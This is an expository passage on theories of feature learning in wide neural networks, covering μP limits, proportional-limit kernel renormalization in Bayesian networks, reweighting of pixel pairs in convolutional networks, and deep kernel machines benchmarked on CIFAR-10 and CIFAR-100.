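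Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, write that the μP limit captures wide convolutional networks on simple tasks such as CIFAR-10, but is "overly optimistic about model performance" when the total data is large compared with the model. They cite earlier work for this, including the experiments on width. The limit keeps the batch size and number of training steps fixed as the width grows, so it leaves out the disadvantage of narrow networks, which increases during training.

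Their own experiments tested a more detailed prediction. A gradient step adds one simple (rank-one) term to a hidden matrix for each example in the batch. After a fixed number of steps, an infinitely wide matrix should therefore keep almost all of its initial singular values, with only a few large ones separating from the rest. Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern, and networks with 256 channels behaved much like those with 2,048. But training changed the whole distribution of singular values in language models and in a 256-channel network trained on ImageNet. Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the large number of outputs is responsible, since a language model may have 50,000 possible next tokens and a width of only 768.

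For convolutional networks, the theory correctly predicts that behaviour stops depending on width, and on CIFAR-10 it predicts the form of the weight changes. The exact equations are often too hard to solve on realistic tasks, so there is no calculated test error to compare with a trained network's. The most useful prediction in practice is that under μP the best learning rate hardly changes with width, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

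### When width and data grow together

The proportional limit accounts for large datasets by taking the width $n$ and the number of training examples $m$ to infinity together, with the load $\alpha=m/n$ fixed. The main results are for Bayesian networks, whose weights are random draws from a posterior. Long training with weight decay and added noise produces such draws, as in the theory of feature learning in recurrent networks. The amount of noise is called the temperature.

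Consider a fully connected network with one hidden layer and readout weights $a_i$. If we hold these fixed and average over the first layer, the covariance of the outputs is

$$q\,K(x,x'),\qquad q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i^2,$$

where $K$ is the NNGP kernel. Under the prior, $q$ is close to 1, and the probability of another value falls as $e^{-\frac n2(q-1-\log q)}$. With a fixed dataset and infinite width, nothing can move $q$ from 1. But the evidence from $m$ labels grows in proportion to $m$, so when $m$ is comparable to $n$ the labels can move it. Treating the outputs as Gaussian for a given $q$ and setting the temperature to zero, the most probable value satisfies

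$$q^2-(1-\alpha)\,q-\alpha s=0,\qquad s=\frac{y^\top K^{-1}y}{m}.$$

$s$ measures how surprising the labels are under the NNGP kernel, and averages 1 for labels drawn from the Gaussian process. If $s=4$, $q$ is 2 when there are as many units as examples, but only 1.03 when there are 100 times as many units as examples.

In regression without noise, rescaling the kernel by $q$ multiplies the variance by $q$ but doesn't change the mean prediction. A finite fully connected network therefore makes the same predictions on average as the infinite one. This fits the finding that ensembles of fully connected networks trained by gradient descent were about as accurate as their kernels.

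Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extended the calculation to deep nonlinear networks. In a linear network, the similarity matrix of a hidden layer follows a Wishart distribution, the distribution of a sum of outer products of independent Gaussian vectors. They assume that the random fluctuations of a nonlinear network have approximately the same form, which they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz. This multiplies the NNGP kernel by $q_1q_2\cdots q_L$, with one factor per layer. Finding the factors requires the NNGP kernel matrix, the training labels and a minimisation over $L$ numbers. It doesn't require a trained network, so the results are predictions rather than fits.

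They compared the theory with posterior samples from networks with 200 units per layer and up to about ten hidden layers, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 as well as artificial data. Averaged over the datasets, the theory accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference between the measured errors and the infinite-width predictions. It was less accurate when both depth and load were large. In ReLU networks with six or more layers and a load of 2.5, the sampled networks' error first settled near the predicted value and then dropped to a much lower one. The drop became sharper in larger networks, so increasing their size does not remove the discrepancy.

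A theory can predict a network's outputs without predicting its hidden layers. In one test with μP scaling, the last hidden layer of a trained network clearly grouped 1,000 photographs into cars and planes. The rescaled kernel has no such grouping, yet it predicted the test error well. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, found something similar in networks with one hidden layer. Training made the first-layer weights correlated and changed the distance between classes in the hidden layer, but the predictions were still those of a Gaussian process with a rescaled kernel.

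Helias and colleagues connect this approach to theories that track the hidden-layer kernels. In deep linear networks the two descriptions are equivalent, because rescaling the output kernel corresponds to adding a term proportional to $yy^\top$ to the hidden-layer kernels. In nonlinear networks, tracking the hidden-layer kernels takes much more computation because it requires solving coupled equations for $m\times m$ matrices.

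### Reweighting pairs of positions

A convolutional network with a flattened readout has a readout weight $a_{cp}$ for each channel $c$ at each pixel $p$. The same averaging, for one hidden layer, now gives

$$k(x,x')=\frac1d\sum_{p,p'}Q_{pp'}\,K_{p,p'}(x,x'),\qquad Q_{pp'}=\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^{n}a_{cp}\,a_{cp'} .$$

A matrix $Q$ replaces the single number $q$. At infinite width with a fixed dataset, $Q$ is the identity and only same-pixel covariances remain, which is why weight sharing has no effect on the flattened kernel. At a finite load, the labels can make the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ non-zero, which brings back the covariances between different pixels. If every entry of $Q$ were $1/d$, the kernel would be that of global average pooling.

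In the example with four pixels in a ring, the flattened kernel between an image and its one-pixel shift was zero, so training on one image gave a prediction of 0 for the other. If training on further images had raised the entries of $Q$ for neighbouring pixels to 0.4 and left its diagonal entries at 1, the kernel between the two images would be 0.1 and the prediction for the shifted image would be 0.4. The network would have learned some shift tolerance from the labels, despite having no pooling.

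*Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (Aiudi and colleagues, 2023) derived this reweighting for networks with one hidden layer. The entry of $Q$ for a pair of positions moves from its infinite-width value when the covariances for that pair are strongly related to the labels. The effect requires both local filters and weight sharing.

Baglioni and colleagues extended the result to deep convolutional networks, where the matrix has an entry for every pair of paths from the output back to a patch of the image. They tested it on 500 training images from Fashion-MNIST, using a three-layer ReLU network with global average pooling and a four-layer network with error-function activations. With 125 channels, a load of 4, the mean predictions for individual test images differed appreciably from the infinite-width ones. The theory reproduced much of this difference, and it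 also reproduced the increase in variance. For a classifier of all ten classes, the theory captured how accuracy changed with width but overestimated many of the shifts in the outputs.

This is a stricter test than comparing accuracies, and the theory's predictions held up reasonably well. But the experiments do not show that reweighting makes convolutional networks better than their kernels. In both two-class tasks, networks with fewer channels, where the reweighting is stronger, had higher test error. In the ten-class task, test accuracy had only a shallow peak at an intermediate width. The networks were also sampled from a posterior rather than trained in the usual way, and 500 images is 1% of CIFAR-10's training set.

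### Deep kernel machines

Deep kernel machines let the whole kernel matrix of each layer adapt to the labels. They come from deep Gaussian processes, whose kernels normally become fixed when the layers are infinitely wide. Deep kernel machines use a modified limit in which the influence of the data grows with the width, so the kernels can still move. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2023), in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines*, maximise the same objective as the graph version: the log-probability of the labels minus $\nu$ times the sum of the distances between each layer's adjustable matrix $G$ and the NNGP kernel $K$ computed from the layer below. Only the step from one layer to the next differs, since $K$ now includes an average along the filter. The distance is

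$$D_{\rm KL}=\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{Tr}(K^{-1}G)-\log\det(K^{-1}G)-m\Big].$$

If $G$ had to be a multiple $qK$ of the kernel $K$, this would equal $\tfrac m2(q-1-\log q)$, the same function of $q$ that the proportional limit gives for a fully connected layer. A deep kernel machine can change the relative similarities of different images as well as rescale $K$.

Each matrix would have 51.2 million rows if it covered every pixel of every CIFAR-10 training image. Milsom and colleagues instead learn a much smaller matrix for a set of artificial inducing points, up to 2,048 in the last layers, and use it to predict the entries for real images. Their largest model took 77 GPU hours and reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.2% for the best fixed kernel. The table shows how the results of a smaller version depended on the penalty.

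| Penalty strength $\nu$ | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Infinite (fixed NNGP kernel) | 53.7 |
| 100 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 87.9 |
| 0.01 | 89.5 |
| 0 | 89.8 |

The first row understates how well fixed kernels can perform. Exact kernels with global average pooling reach about 78% on the same data, so much of the deficit probably comes from the inducing points. The last row is more informative about the theory, because the model was most accurate with no penalty. Its accuracy therefore does not depend on staying near the NNGP kernel, although its probability estimates were worse without the penalty.

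Milsom, Anson and Aitchison raised the accuracy to 94.5% in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024). During training, they replaced each learned matrix with a random Wishart draw around it, which reduces overfitting much as dropout does, and they used faster arithmetic to train for 1,200 epochs. A neural network with the same layout scored 94.6% with the Adam optimiser and 95.4% with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay. On CIFAR-100, the kernel machine scored 75.3%, while the network scored 74.1% with Adam and 79.4% with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay.

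The kernel machine and the Adam-trained network had nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that does not show that the kernel machine predicts the network. The average log-likelihood on the test labels, which also reflects how confident the predictions are, was −0.36 for the kernel machine and −1.30 for the network, so the two gave very different probabilities. The 2024 model also uses the $e^{\rho-1}$ kernel in place of the ReLU formula. It has no weights or hidden units, learns its kernels by gradient ascent on the training labels, and took almost six times as long per epoch as the network.

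Milsom and colleagues conclude that lack of representation learning is increasingly likely to be the main reason NNGP kernels do worse than networks. Their results support this, since a method built entirely from kernels came close to a network's accuracy once its kernels could adapt. But the adaptive models also had learned inducing points and a classification loss, which the 91.2% kernel lacked, so the improvement over that kernel is not due to representation learning alone.
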